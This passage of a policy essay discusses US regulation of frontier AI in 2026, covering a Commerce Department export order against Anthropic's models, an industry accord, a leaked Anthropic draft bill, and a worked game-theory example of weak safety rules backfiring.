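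Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The letter used the part of a catch-all control that applies when officials tell an exporter it needs a licence. Commerce had written a similar letter to Consarc in 1990 about four furnaces for one buyer. Such letters usually concern specific parties that may be involved in weapons programmes, and Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Lawfare, it was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the control list, but Trump removed them.

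It is unclear whether export law covers chatbots, because a company may not have "exported" anything when a person abroad types a question and receives an answer (Harvard Law Review). If it hasn't, Commerce needs a new law before it can reliably use licences to control chatbots.

About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that its safeguards were appropriate for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Both models became available again on 1 July.

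The episode changed what "voluntary" meant for other companies. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *License to model* (2026) how voluntary the government's pre-release review really is. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The free-market R Street objects that Anthropic got even less process than the voluntary scheme would have given it.

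A threat of regulation encourages restraint only if companies know what conduct will avert it. Anthropic had some of the most extensive safeguards in the industry and still received the order, in a secret letter without warning. A rival could reasonably conclude that safeguards offered little protection from the government. The order may also have made customers more cautious. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

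### An accord, a bill and the charge of capture

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including external checks and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said that day the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu describes the accord as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws, but a signatory that ignores it today faces no legal penalty.

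In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He suggested making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get ahead. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed them as "regulatory capture".

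The charge is understandable because a law that slows every developer equally keeps the leading company ahead, and Karpf describes Anthropic as the leader. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Critics had a different complaint after a draft bill leaked. Anthropic had shown the bill privately to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits chemical and nuclear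 weapons, which SB 53 covers. The bill would also override some state laws.

Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. That rule would stop a developer from paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again next year may still be reluctant to report a bad one.

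*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft AI bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that its ideas on pacing were too new to put into legislative language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rejects this defense because a company that circulates a bill shows Congress what it is asking for. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

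Sacks fears rules that burden Anthropic's competitors, while Hashim fears rules too weak to burden Anthropic. One law could justify both fears if it required costly paperwork from everyone but rarely let officials stop a release. To test for capture, v. Engelhardt and Maurer looked at whether newcomers supported the stricter standard. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably when Amodei called in September for slower development, but they run large companies, so support from small developers would be better evidence against capture.

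### A rule for the wrong company

Even a well-meant law can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. Many businesses sell products built on a model that somebody else trained. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled how such a business and the model's developer react to regulation. PNAS has since published the paper, and one of the researchers explained it for general readers in Fast Company Middle East.

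In the model, a regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the application company or both. The developer then makes its AI model safe up to some level, and the application company adds to that. The two share the revenue, which rises with the quality of the finished product.

A simple version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each of two companies earns 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and contributing x units costs a company x². Without regulation, each contributes 1 unit, because adding more would cost it more than the addition earned. The product has a safety level of 2, and each company makes a profit of 4 − 1 = 3.

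Now the law requires the application company alone to reach a safety level of 1.6, which is below the product's current level of 2. The developer can then contribute nothing, because the application company must supply all 1.6 units. The developer loses 0.8 in revenue but saves 1 in costs, so it gains 0.2, while the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

| Rule | Developer contributes | Application company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
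|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Application company must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, application company 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

When the law sets a suitable minimum for both, the product is safer and both companies make more money than without regulation. Each would have liked to contribute more from the start if it had been sure the other would too. This example splits the revenue equally, but Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over the split, and they find both effects in a wide range of cases.

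The result applies less well to weapons. In this example customers pay more for a safer product, but few people would pay extra for a chatbot because it refuses to help a poisoner. The backfiring effect also requires a developer that would have invested in safety without the law. Anthropic and OpenAI have weapons safeguards they could cut back, but a developer that never had any has none to cut. The lesson is that a law shouldn't leave weapons safeguards to the companies that build on a model, because those companies didn't choose its training data and can't protect its weights.

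### How far does the comparison with trade hold?

In the six cases Loke reviewed, self-governance was more likely when the danger was obvious, the government seemed ready to step in, the field was small, and gatekeepers and respected scientists supported it. Advanced AI has most of these features. For example, only a few American companies lead the field, whereas more than 700 companies sell custom DNA.

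AI developers can also see more of a customer's project than most suppliers can. Iraq divided its centrifuge drawings among four firms so that none would see the whole design. Someone who asks one chatbot about every step of making a weapon leaves all the questions in one company's records. A careful attacker could divide the questions among several companies, so those companies have good reason to share warnings.

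These advantages disappear once a capable model's weights are public. A pump maker that abandons self-policing has to make a separate sale to each buyer and risks being caught each time. A developer that publishes weights supplies every future user at once and can't undo it. A buyer who approaches several pump makers risks being reported at each refusal, but someone who downloads a model is never refused, so the authorities get no warning.

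The danger is also harder to measure. Inspectors could find Leybold's welders in the Iraqi desert and read the maker's name, but advice carries no such label. Rost offers two explanations for why voluntary AI commitments score so badly as a form of oversight: the companies may have designed them to be weak, or the most capable systems may be too hard for outsiders to assess. A better law could fix weak design, but assessing the systems would be as hard for a government inspector as for a voluntary auditor. Rost's six cases can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

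### The case for voluntary standards first

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." The best argument for this position is that developers know their models better than officials do, and that tests and safeguards change every few months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He wants governments to act faster, but the comparison also suggests that a detailed law could be out of date by the time it takes effect. And if American rules let Chinese developers take the lead, American safeguards would protect fewer people.

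Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that such leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up safeguards for speed gets only a brief advantage. Abiri also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, although most research on regulation's effect on innovation concerns environmental rules. Supporters of the voluntary approach could answer that a costly rule might erase a lead as small as 2%. But they would still have to explain what happens when one company ignores the standard, a problem the September accord doesn't resolve.

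### The case for legal duties now

If the law requires every developer to test for weapons-relevant capabilities and guard against misuse, none can win customers by skipping the work, and OpenAI has less reason to use its competitor clause. In May 2026, after reports that the White House was considering oversight of tests before release, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called the move a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*). Other industries show that legal oversight can work. Rost rates American regulation of AI medical devices "strong" on accountability, because the regulator sees the evidence, questions it in public and can order a product off the market. But most of those devices do one narrow job, which makes them much easier to assess than a general-purpose model.

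The strongest objection to mandatory controls is that officials may use them badly. The order against Anthropic was a legal control backed by penalties. It cut off honest scientists along with everyone else, and it did nothing about Kimi K3, whose weights appeared a few weeks later. A clear statute with published standards and a right of appeal would be better than a secret letter, but it still wouldn't stop someone in California from downloading a foreign company's published model. Supporters can fairly respond that the strongest closed models are most likely to help with something new, and that the law can reach their developers.

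### The case for controlling physical inputs instead

If nobody can recall a published model, governments could focus on things that an attacker can't download. DNA has to come from a supplier or a machine, and a screening rule works the same way whether the customer's design came from Claude, Kimi or a textbook. The new federal policy on DNA purchases (NSTM-6) already gives officials a way to test suppliers. This approach also leaves researchers free to ask a chatbot about viruses. Its costs fall on a much smaller industry, and many of that industry's leading firms have asked for the law.

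But screening has to work against capable people. Nearly every supplier in the MIT test shipped the disguised DNA, and better AI models may help more people disguise an order. Laufer and colleagues' result also suggests that an AI company may spend less on its own safeguards if it expects DNA suppliers to catch the dangerous orders, although AI developers and DNA suppliers don't share revenue as the companies in the model do. Abiri treats order screening and model testing as parts of the same defence, and an attacker who has to get past both is more likely to fail.

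DNA screening also does nothing to stop chemical or nuclear weapons. Controlling the physical inputs for those weapons means relying on the same export controls that buyers have been evading since the 1980s.
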